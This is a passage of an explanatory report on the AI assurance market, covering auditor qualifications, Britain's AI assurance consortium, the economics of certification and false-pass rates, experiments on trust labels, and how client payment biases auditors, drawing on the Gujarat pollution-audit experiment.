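| ForHumanity's auditor programme | People who will audit against ForHumanity's criteria | Those criteria and how to apply them | ForHumanity writes the criteria |

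Of these, AAIA gives a client the most evidence of audit experience, though much of it comes from the qualification that holders already had. AIGP is useful for someone who runs a company's AI policy, but it isn't an auditing qualification or a sound basis for hiring an auditor. The lead auditor course suits the interview vendor's management audit, but it would do little to prepare anyone to measure how the vendor's software scores people who stammer.

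Price is a poor guide to a course's quality, but the speed some sellers promise is a reason for caution. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a brochure from a company that issues credentials, presents each of five steps to becoming a recognised auditor as achievable in "weeks, not years". It also advertises a guide to the 37 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, but the annex has 38. The error is small but awkward in material meant to train people to audit against that annex.

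The UK government found it difficult to establish the quality of existing certifications in AI assurance. When it published its roadmap in September 2025, none of them came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. A programme can be good without that accreditation, but clients then have only the issuer's own claims about its quality to rely on.

### Knowing the standard and finding the fault

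AAIA and AIGP both rely on multiple-choice exams. These are cheap to run, treat candidates in different countries alike and leave no room for a lenient examiner. They can also test more than memory, for instance by describing a situation and asking what the auditor should do next. But candidates know from the question that there is something to notice, so the exam doesn't test whether they would notice it unprompted in a real client's files.

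A multiple-choice exam might ask which document should record the effects of interview software on applicants. A candidate who has memorised ISO/IEC 42001 will choose "the AI system impact assessment". A practical exam would give the same candidate the vendor's 40-page impact assessment, which discusses accents, age and gender at length but never mentions speech impairments. The candidate could answer the multiple-choice question correctly and still miss this omission after reading all 40 pages.

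Auditors still need to know the standard, because they can't record a nonconformity without saying which requirement the vendor has broken. For governance audits, a test of the standard therefore measures a necessary part of the job. Relying on such a test alone is risky, however, because candidates can prepare for the questions instead of the work. GSDC, for example, promises in its brochure that the contents are fully aligned with the exam.

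A practical exam needs to be long enough to distinguish good auditors from mediocre ones. Suppose an examiner hides 10 faults of similar difficulty in a set of company records and requires candidates to find 7. A strong candidate with a 90% chance of finding each fault will pass 99% of the time. A weak one with a 60% chance should fail, but will pass about 38% of the time through luck. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 28, the weak candidate's chance of passing falls to about 13%, while the strong one is almost certain to pass. The longer exam takes much more time to write, sit and mark, which helps explain why multiple-choice exams are appealing.

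The exam also has to include records with no faults. Otherwise, a candidate who objects to everything would get full marks, and in practice would raise many false alarms for clients. Examiners should count both missed faults and false alarms when marking.

An issuer could also give the same case file to dozens of its certified auditors and check whether they reach the same verdict. Clients would learn more from the results than from a list of syllabus topics. The raw agreement rate can mislead, however. If two auditors each pass 90% of clients at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an agreement rate of 85% between auditors with that pass rate would be hardly better than chance.

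Chowdhury's experience suggests a limit to all such exams. When the client and evaluator have to define a good result together, there is no answer key. An examiner can still check whether a candidate's test would detect a known fault, or ask several experts to mark the candidate's reasoning, as universities do with dissertations. These methods cost more and again rely on the examiner's personal judgement, but they are closer to the work Chowdhury and Brown describe.

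### When one body writes, teaches and certifies

A body that writes the audit criteria, sells the course and certifies the graduates has reasons to be lenient with students, because those who expect to fail won't enrol and every graduate helps promote the criteria. Its graduates may also be the least likely to notice a flaw in the criteria, since they learned to audit by applying them.

It is reasonable for issuers to teach their own criteria, because the people who wrote them usually understand them best, and in a new field nobody else may be ready to teach them. ISACA and IAPP both let candidates take their exams without buying their training. ForHumanity leaves audits to others, so it doesn't earn an audit fee by approving a weak system. Audit Workshop teaches a standard written by ISO and IEC, and a separate organisation recognises it as a training provider.

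The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024 treats training and certification by the same legal entity as a threat to impartiality, but does not forbid the combination. The certification body has to show that its certification decisions are independent of its training, and it can't suggest that buying its course gives candidates an advantage. An issuer that wanted to prove this to clients could publish separate pass rates for people who took its course and people who prepared elsewhere. A large gap might only mean that the course is good, so the issuer would also need an outside reviewer to assess how difficult the exam is.

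BABL AI is different because it both trains auditors and sells audits. Its teachers have done audits themselves, which is a major advantage when so many courses lack practical use. But its certificate shows that a graduate has learned what one firm considers a good audit, and other firms may work differently. Brown seems to want an outside check, since he told Fathom that accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build for the field.

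### Britain's attempt to create a profession

Britain is trying to agree on what AI auditors should know before anyone certifies that knowledge. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap that promised it. BCS, the chartered institute for IT professionals, leads the consortium for an initial year, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it.

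BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out the work for that year. The consortium is to produce a framework of the skills different assurance jobs require, and a voluntary code of ethics covering behaviour, independence and accountability. It will also specify what information auditors need from clients, recommend data standards that work across borders, and advise on how the profession should develop. Practitioners will probably use a register to show that they follow the code. BCS leaves open whether the profession should eventually rely on certification or registration, and how the profession should treat auditors who work inside the companies they check.

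According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, these are building blocks for a future certification scheme that will probably start with AI auditing, the most mature part of the market. techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

A voluntary code can help honest auditors resist pressure. An auditor who refuses to delete an embarrassing finding can point to a rule that competitors should also follow. But if the register is voluntary too, a client that dislikes the rule can hire an unregistered auditor, and an auditor BCS removes could keep selling audits. The code would have more force if large buyers or regulators accepted only registered auditors. The consortium can recommend this but can't require it.

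The membership gives mixed evidence about whose needs the profession will serve. The other core members are the national accreditation body, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, is the member most likely to speak for job applicants and others whom AI systems assess. Several others would gain work or income from a larger assurance market, and techUK's members include companies that auditors would examine. BCS's experience makes it a natural choice to lead, but also gives it an interest in the outcome. It already offers a certificate in the ethical development of AI, and it had called for registration of assurance professionals before the government chose it.

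techUK has asked for flexibility. In an earlier paper on jobs in responsible AI, techUK recommended certification that recognises several paths to expertise, with clear boundaries between ethics, audit and compliance work. Several paths make sense when useful recruits include statisticians, lawyers and speech therapists. They also make a certificate harder to interpret unless all the candidates, whatever their path, have to pass the same practical test. The boundaries would help clients more directly, because the person who wrote a company's AI policy shouldn't later be the one who audits it.

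*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of BCS members in which 35% called AI the single biggest skills gap and four in five wanted some form of recognised ethics training or certification. These figures suggest that a register would attract applicants, although members of a professional body are more likely than most people to value qualifications. The figures aren't evidence that ethics training makes audits better.

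### After the change of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, soon after the launch, and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the roadmap and convened the consortium. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes AI policy as the most fragmented area after the reorganisation. The business department took over AI adoption, while the AI Security Institute moved to the centre of government.

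The UK government's fact sheet on these transfers, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention AI assurance. In *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, Penketh wrote for BCS that the organisation was still waiting for official confirmation of where the consortium would sit. But Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced the consortium, kept responsibility for AI and gained the right to attend Cabinet.

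The work survived. In September, BCS deputy president Emma Logan told a conference in Edinburgh that BCS was leading the consortium. techUK's *One year on* (2026), for a meeting later that month, listed the code of ethics and the skills framework as under way and set out a plan to test the framework against practitioners' experience. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) still described delivery of the roadmap as well under way on 30 November. Buckley works for techUK, which helps to deliver the roadmap, so her view of its progress may be generous, but it is good evidence that the consortium still exists.

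If the consortium keeps to its one-year term, the skills framework and the code should be ready by about June 2027, with certification coming later. British firms that want to help the interview vendor prepare for its EU duties in December 2027 will therefore probably have to keep training their own auditors, and the vendor will have to judge the firms much as it does now. It can ask for names of the people who would do the work, examples of faults they have found, and the name of someone who watched them find one.

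## What a certificate is worth to the company that buys it

An employer choosing between two vendors of interview software can compare prices and watch demonstrations, but it can't easily tell whose scores are fair. The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of market in 1970, using used cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons", in American slang) and buyers don't.

Suppose employers would pay £100,000 a year for a licence to sound software and £40,000 for a licence to unsound software, whose scores are too unreliable or unfair to depend on. Half the software on sale is sound. Employers can't tell which half, so they offer the average, £70,000. If sound software costs £80,000 to provide, because it needs good data and thorough testing, its vendors lose money and leave the market. Employers notice that only unsound software remains, and the price falls to £40,000.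 Vendors can't sell sound software at a profit, even though employers would pay £20,000 more than it costs to provide if they could identify it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think an AI company that pays for safety teams and hires people to attack its own systems can't charge more for the result if careless competitors make the same safety claims. In their view, publishing test results doesn't fully solve the problem, because buyers can't be sure the results are true. Publishing them also gives regulators, rivals and potential plaintiffs a list of the company's weaknesses, a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids.

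### When a certificate works as a signal

Economists call an action a *signal* if it reveals what kind of firm is taking it. A certificate does this only if good firms gain from seeking one and bad firms would lose, after counting the fee, staff time and the risk of failing.

Suppose a certificate brings any vendor £200,000 in extra business, and an attempt to get one costs £60,000. A vendor of sound software has a 95% chance of passing, so it expects £190,000 in extra business and applies. A vendor of unsound software with a 20% chance expects only £40,000, so it would lose £20,000 on average by applying. If its chance of passing were 90%, it would expect £180,000 and apply too. Raising the fee could deter it, but would also deter small vendors with good software.

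An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 rarely ends in a final refusal, because the vendor can correct its faults and try again. This improves a bad firm if the corrections are real, but if they are cosmetic it just gives the firm more chances to pass. A bad firm with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two independent attempts.

The standard also costs some kinds of bad firm more than others. A vendor with no risk assessment has to pay to create one. But a vendor that sets itself a lenient limit on bias spends no more on certification than one with a strict limit, and probably less on its software. The certificate can therefore distinguish organised firms from disorganised ones, but it doesn't show how strict their limits are.

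### How much a buyer learns

The value of a certificate to a relying party depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of applicants' systems that are sound, *a* the pass rate of sound systems and *f* the false-pass rate, the probability that an unsound system passes. The probability that a certified system is sound is then

P(sound | certified) = p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·f)

If half the systems are sound and 95% of those pass, a false-pass rate of 0.2 (the share of unsound systems that pass) means the probability that a certified system is sound is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.1), or about 0.83. An employer who started with even odds can be fairly confident. With a false-pass rate of 0.9, the probability is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.45), or about 0.51, and the employer has learned almost nothing. The table shows how the probability varies when 95% of sound systems pass.

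| Share of applicants' systems that are sound | False-pass rate 0.2 | False-pass rate 0.5 | False-pass rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 83% | 66% | 51% |
| 80% | 95% | 88% | 81% |

In the bottom row, four out of five certified systems are sound even though the certificate is nearly worthless, because most of the software was sound to begin with. A certifier could point to its clients' good record without having contributed to it. The table understates the benefit of strictness. A low false-pass rate discourages vendors of unsound software from applying, which raises the share of sound systems among applicants.

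The answer also depends on what "sound" means. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may rarely pass a company that has no working procedures, but it may pass unfair software about as often as fair software. In that case, *f* is close to *a* for fairness, and the certificate barely changes the employer's estimate of whether the software is fair.

### What one easy pass costs everyone else

Suppose 1,000 vendors apply, half of them with sound software, and the false-pass rate is 0.2. The certifier passes 475 sound products and 100 unsound ones. If employers pay what a licence is worth on average, they will offer about £89,600 for certified software and £43,500 for the rest. Sound software is profitable again, provided certification adds less than £9,600 to the cost of a licence.

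If one more vendor of unsound software finds a lenient auditor and passes, it gains about £46,000 on each licence it sells. Every other certified vendor can charge about £86 less per licence, which few of them will notice. But if all the vendors look for lenient auditors and the false-pass rate rises to 0.9, the price of a certified licence falls to about £70,800, below the £80,000 that sound software costs to provide. Each client therefore gains from an easy pass, even though they all lose if easy passes become common. A certifier that depends on clients' fees also has its own reasons to grant easy passes.

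Even then, vendors might keep buying certificates. Employers would offer only £60,000 for uncertified software, because they would wonder why the vendor lacked a certificate that was so easy to get. Strong sales of certificates therefore aren't evidence that employers learn much from them.

### How SOC 2 became a condition of sale

A certificate is worth most to a vendor when it can't make the sale without one. This happened with *SOC 2* (System and Organization Controls 2), under which an independent auditor reports on how securely a company manages its customers' data. No law required it, but according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, large business customers began to demand independent evidence of security before choosing a vendor, and the demand spread through supply chains. An interview vendor whose customers want a SOC 2 report, for example, has a reason to ask for one from the company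 that makes its speech recogniser. SOC 2 is evidence that buyers can create such a requirement, but it is less useful for estimating how long one would take for AI, because Papakonstantinou and colleagues give no figures for how far or how fast SOC 2 spread.

This kind of requirement saves a buyer from investigating every vendor itself. But if any report from any auditor lets a vendor bid, the vendor has little reason to pay for a stricter audit. The buyer's security staff might read the report closely, but a purchasing department may only check that it exists.

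Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that AI certification will spread in the same way, but they find little sign of it so far. In their comparison of ten instruments, published in July 2026, they gave six no credit for the signal they give buyers, and gave partial credit to the EU AI Act, Canada's algorithmic impact assessment and IEEE's CertifAIEd. They rated only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services, as strong, because it is a recognised consumer mark with documented value in procurement.

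The publisher, the Digital Trust Council, advocates certification and so has an interest in this finding. The choice of instruments also affects the count. Papakonstantinou and colleagues picked examples from different categories, such as UNESCO's ethics recommendation, a set of safety tests for language models and a company's in-house tools. None of these was meant to help a buyer compare vendors. Of the six instruments that received no credit, only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a third-party certificate, so the case that certification gives buyers no signal depends largely on that one rating.

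The rating looks too harsh for business-to-business sales. Salesforce and Anthropic both display their certificates, which companies seldom do unless they expect some customers to care. But the vendors' expectation doesn't show that any buyer has refused to sign without a certificate. A count of tenders and contracts that require ISO/IEC 42001 would be much better evidence than the ratings or the vendors' announcements.

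In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British technology department, DSIT, announced AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire for companies that draws partly on ISO/IEC 42001, and said it hoped to build the tool into public procurement. But companies would fill it in themselves, so a supplier could satisfy the government without hiring a certifier.

### Insurers, investors and courts

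An insurer loses money if it trusts a bad certificate, so it has more reason than most relying parties to care about the false-pass rate. Suppose sound interview software leads to an average of £10,000 a year in claims and unsound software to £50,000. If half the software on the market is sound, the insurer has to charge each vendor at least £30,000 a year. It could charge a certified vendor about £17,000 if the false-pass rate is 0.2, but only about £29,500 if the rate is 0.9. The certificate therefore saves the vendor about £13,000 a year at the lower rate and about £500 at the higher one.

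*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, a blog post by Armilla, which sells AI insurance, predicts that insurers that price AI risk accurately will charge less to organisations that have sought independent assurance. To set an accurate discount, insurers need enough claims to compare certified and uncertified companies, and they don't yet have decades of AI claims as they do for cars. The insurance attached to AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, will produce some of this evidence.

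Investors might welcome a certificate, because they say they value responsible AI but can't judge it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought their firm had the expertise to assess the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, though, and investors who agree that responsible companies do better may not pay more for a share in one.

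In a lawsuit or an investigation, a certificate can help a company show that it took care, though it doesn't prove that the company obeyed the law. British companies seem to want such help. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing rules. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already recommends that online services consider external assessments when they assess their own risks, according to *AI Assurance*, a publication from the DRCF, a group of British regulators. Such an assessment improves the evidence a company can give the regulator but doesn't excuse a breach.

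An audit can also hurt the company in court. If the auditors record that the interview software marks down people who stammer, and the vendor then does nothing, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the report to show that the vendor knew.

California's Senate Bill 813 proposed much stronger protection. It would have exempted developers from tort liability (claims for harm outside a contract) if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models. This would encourage developers to seek review, but it would benefit those with unsound products most. In the insurance example, an exemption would save the vendor of unsound software £50,000 a year and the vendor of sound software £10,000. The more a certificate protects its holder from lawsuits, the lower its false-pass rate has to be to keep firms with unsound products from applying.

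### Do labels make people trust AI?

Members of the public rarely read audit reports. In focus groups with 35 people for DSIT, participants judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark. They also said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. Several experiments on whether a label on an AI system raises trust have produced conflicting results.

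*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and sex. Each person chose one high-stakes scenario, such as hiring or a medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations. They rated how much they would trust the AI, read about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same AI again as if it had the label. Trust rose in both scenarios, and more when the stakes were high. But the study had no comparison group, and participants who answered the same question again after reading about the label could guess what the researchers hoped to see.

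de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Their fictional product, MyJob, decided which job applicants to invite for interview. In the first study, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job through MyJob. Those who saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it. A second study, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and this raised trust further. In a third, people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less, so a vendor might buy a certificate just to avoid looking worse than its competitors.

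*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found that neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof significantly changed how much people trusted an automated financial adviser or how much they invested. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Some had an automated adviser with no quality mark, some had one certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, some had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, and some had a certified human adviser. News of whether the investment had made or lost money had a much clearer effect on trust.

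| Experiment | What people rated | Difference with a label or certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | Trust, 0 to 100 | From 49.4 to 58.5 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | Trust, 0 to 100 | From 66.7 to 73.3 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first study | Intention to use, 1 to 7 | 1.10 points higher |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second study | Intention to use, 1 to 7 | 2.21 points higher with the simple label, 2.46 with the detailed one |
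| Tausch and colleagues | Trust, 1 to 5 | From 3.16 to 3.06, not significant |
| Tausch and colleagues | Amount invested | From about €51,700 to €54,500, not significant |

One likely reason for the conflict is what participants read about the certificate. Tausch and colleagues told them that TÜV had checked the adviser's standards and processes, but that this check did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. This accurately describes most management certificates, and it may have cancelled the effect. Even among the positive results, the size of the effect is uncertain, since the simple label raised the intention to use MyJob twice as much in the second study as in the first. All three teams used hypothetical situations, so none observed people risking their own money or a real job application.

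Smaller differences in wording can also have an effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

People will pay for a label if its guarantee is strong enough. In an experiment on personalised AI in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a privacy label that guaranteed no data leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose to use the personalised AI bid more than the theory predicted. But no real certifier can guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

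The positive results are good for the vendor but less clearly good for the public. People trusted MyJob more because of a label the researchers had invented, and they couldn't find out how strict the audit behind it was. A label from a lax certifier might have raised trust just as much. Some people interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues worried about "blind trust", and only 2 of 12 thought the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. Tausch and colleagues describe an older case in which a seal for online shops covered business and security practices, but customers took it as a sign of better products.

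### Finding faults before customers do

Internal improvement is the one benefit that doesn't depend on what outsiders believe. An audit that finds a fault in the interview software is useful to the vendor even if nobody else hears about it. The DRCF notes that independent assessors can provide analysis a company couldn't produce itself and test systems for companies that lack the staff.

A vendor that wants this benefit should prefer a strict auditor. Suppose its software is unsound and repairing it would cut expected claims from £50,000 a year to £10,000. An auditor with a false-pass rate of 0.2 has an 80% chance of finding the fault, which makes the audit worth £32,000 a year to the vendor, before the cost of repairs. With a false-pass rate of 0.9, the audit is worth £4,000 a year. In the earlier example, however, a certificate was worth £200,000 in sales. A vendor that needs to win a contract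 next month may reasonably decide not to risk having the fault found now.

The economic analysis for DSIT suggests that most users of assurance currently want to reduce risks to their reputation and may not appreciate its other benefits. A thorough audit can protect a company's reputation by preventing a scandal, but a superficial audit can also protect it as long as no scandal occurs.

### A market the government wants to grow

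The UK government commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the AI assurance market and identify obstacles to its growth. Frontier counted 524 firms in 2024: 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other lines of business, 84 specialists and 33 companies that use AI and carry out assurance in-house. Together they contributed about £1.01 billion in *gross value added* (GVA), the value of what they produced minus the value of what they bought in to produce it. The specialists accounted for £360 million of this. The total covers advice, training and software tools as well as audits, and DSIT said at the time that Britain had no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance. Certificates could therefore have made up only a small part of the £1.01 billion.

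Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. It assumed that growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many obstacles remained. The government's September 2025 roadmap put the market at over £18.8 billion that year if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, but it doesn't show how the government calculated this. Starting from 2024, the lower projection requires growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years, and the higher one about 30%.

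| Sector or projection | GVA |
|---|---|
| UK AI assurance, 2024 | £1.01 billion |
| UK AI assurance by 2035, if past growth continues | £6.53 billion |
| UK AI assurance by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption fall | £18.8 billion |
| Whole UK cyber security sector, 2026 report | £9.1 billion |
| Whole UK AI sector, 2024 | £11.8 billion |

The figures for the two whole sectors come from the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* and its *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. Compared with them, the £18.8 billion projection looks ambitious, since AI assurance would have to add more to the economy in 2035 than the entire British AI sector did in 2024. This is possible, as the AI sector's own GVA doubled in a year, but the projection is better read as the government's hope than as a forecast. techUK still uses it to promote the market.

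This hope affects how strict assurance is likely to be. GVA rises with auditors' fees, whether or not their audits are any good. The government also wants assurance to speed up the adoption of AI, and an auditor who often advises against using a system does little for that aim in the short run. In the same roadmap, the government admits that the quality of the services on sale is unclear. Assurance is meant to solve Akerlof's problem of buyers who lack information, but Frontier Economics lists the same problem among the main ones in the assurance market.

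In the long run, strict certification should help the certification market grow, because buyers who discover that certificates mean little will stop paying for them. But buyers may take years to find out, and politicians and certifiers can benefit from growth in the meantime.

Subsidies would make it even more important for certifiers to be strict. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in remarks that Computer Weekly published, suggested that policymakers could fund or subsidise the use of certification schemes. This would help small vendors with sound software who may not be able to afford the £60,000 attempt in the earlier example. However, if the government paid half, a vendor of unsound software with a 20% chance of passing would also find it worth applying, since it would spend £30,000 for an expected gain of £40,000. To keep such vendors out, the certifier would have to reduce the false-pass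 rate to below 15%.

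## Who pays the auditor and how payment affects findings

A certifier that wants a low false-pass rate has to fail some of the companies that pay its fees. The interview vendor chose its own certification body and can choose another when its certificate expires. Both sides know this before the audit starts, which can affect what the auditors examine and how they describe it, even without bribery or lying.

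### How a client influences its auditor

Letting vendors choose their certifier can make certification less reliable even when every certifier is honest. Suppose three certifiers would pass unfair software with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and none of them changes its methods to please a client. If vendors of unfair software picked a certifier at random, about a third of them would pass. If they all picked the most lenient one, 60% would. Raji and colleagues report a real example from emissions testing, where car owners tend to abandon stations that fail their cars.

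The threat of switching also puts pressure on the auditors, because their firm would lose the vendor's yearly surveillance audits and renewal. If the firm also sells the vendor training, policy advice or monitoring software, a harsh finding may endanger contracts worth more than the audit, and the auditors may have to criticise their colleagues' work. Familiarity adds to the pressure, since an auditor who objects to the vendor's 8-point limit in the seventh year has to explain why it was acceptable in the first six.

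The vendor can also influence the result without using money. It can set a scope that excludes the riskiest use of its software, decide which records and staff the auditors see, and insist on approving the report before publication. Raji and colleagues cite a study of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory monitoring, in which the auditors missed several major violations. Its author blamed this partly on managers screening the documents and interviews beforehand, a problem that changing who paid the auditors would not have solved.

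### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment changes findings comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator.

The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably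 not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

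- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, which they had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

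Late in the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system had placed 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit, compared with the 7% that auditors had reported above it.

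The table compares the two systems. The figures for all pollutants follow from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
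| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as compliant when only 55.7% were, so they falsely passed 28.8% of all readings. The reform cut this share to 5.4%, a fall of about 80%. Of the readings that exceeded the limit, auditors passed at least 65% (28.8/44.3) under the old system and at least 14% (5.4/38.5) under the reform. A regulator who saw a compliant reading could be at most 66% sure that it was true under the old system, hardly better than the 56% without any audit, and up to 92% sure under the reform.

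In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Those plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because truthful reports led plants to clean up mainly when they had reason to fear severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one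 and a half times the limit.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because a few very dirty plants affect the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

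The experiment also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no backchecks can keep the extra money without doing the extra work. With backchecks alone, auditors known for leniency still win clients. An auditor assigned at random still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

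### What carries over to AI

The auditor's incentive to be lenient carries over most directly to AI audits. Like the plants, the interview vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and it can usually judge the auditor's leniency better than its customers can. The experiment also suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are weak protection on their own, since Gujarat had all three while auditors were misreporting more than a quarter of the readings.

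Backchecks could work for some AI audits. A second tester can run the vendor's software on the same 900 pairs of interviews, or on a fresh set, and compare the gap between equally good candidates with the first tester's result. If certifiers published these gaps, researchers could also look for bunching. With a limit of 4 points, a cluster of results between 3.7 and 3.9 would warrant investigation. It wouldn't prove fraud, because vendors might have tuned their software to just meet the limit. The Gujarat researchers could rule out the equivalent explanation only because they had the backchecks.

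An audit of a management system is harder to repeat. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a bonus for matching a second auditor's opinion might reward the most conventional judgement. An audit of a frontier developer takes far longer than three one-day visits, and the auditor may need months to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. Gujarat also had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, while few organisations can examine a frontier developer.

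The biggest difference is that most AI audits are voluntary, so a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline the audit. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, and even so about 30% of those in the study filed no report in a given year. Random assignment would work best where a law, an insurer or a large customer insists on an audit.

### Consultancy and long relationships

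The Gujarat auditors mainly sold audits. Large accounting firms also sell advice, and the energy company Enron bought both from Arthur Andersen before collapsing in 2001. Many people think Andersen accepted accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion partly because it feared losing a lucrative client.

Raji and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence. One study found that financial auditors did worse audits for clients willing to buy other services from them in future. In another, emissions testing stations with more chances to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. Pay consultants who also sold other services to a company recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. But at least one study, of expert reports for takeover targets, found that the chance to sell other services didn't lower the reports' quality. Most of this research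 compares firms that differ in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but similar results from such different trades are hard to dismiss.

In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. But an auditor who knows a client well also knows where to look, which may be why the evidence on making auditors rotate is mixed. In one study of financial auditing, changing the lead partner had few benefits. However, companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that a newcomer notices errors. For the interview vendor, a new auditor might question the 8-point limit but take a year to discover that the speech recogniser comes from another company.

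### HireVue and Pymetrics

Both of these real hiring-software companies had a large say in their own audits. ORCAA audited HireVue's assessments for early-career and campus recruitment, and HireVue set the scope. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue also controlled what the public heard about the results through its public relations channels. Birhane and colleagues add that critics found the audit too general to support any specific demand for change.

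The outside academics who audited Pymetrics called their method a "cooperative audit", and the company helped decide which questions they would ask. Cooperation helps the auditors because the company knows its code and can explain strange results, but a company is unlikely to suggest the questions that would embarrass it most.

These accounts come from academics who favour stronger outside oversight. They show that each client influenced the questions its auditors asked, but not that ORCAA or the Pymetrics team reported anything false.

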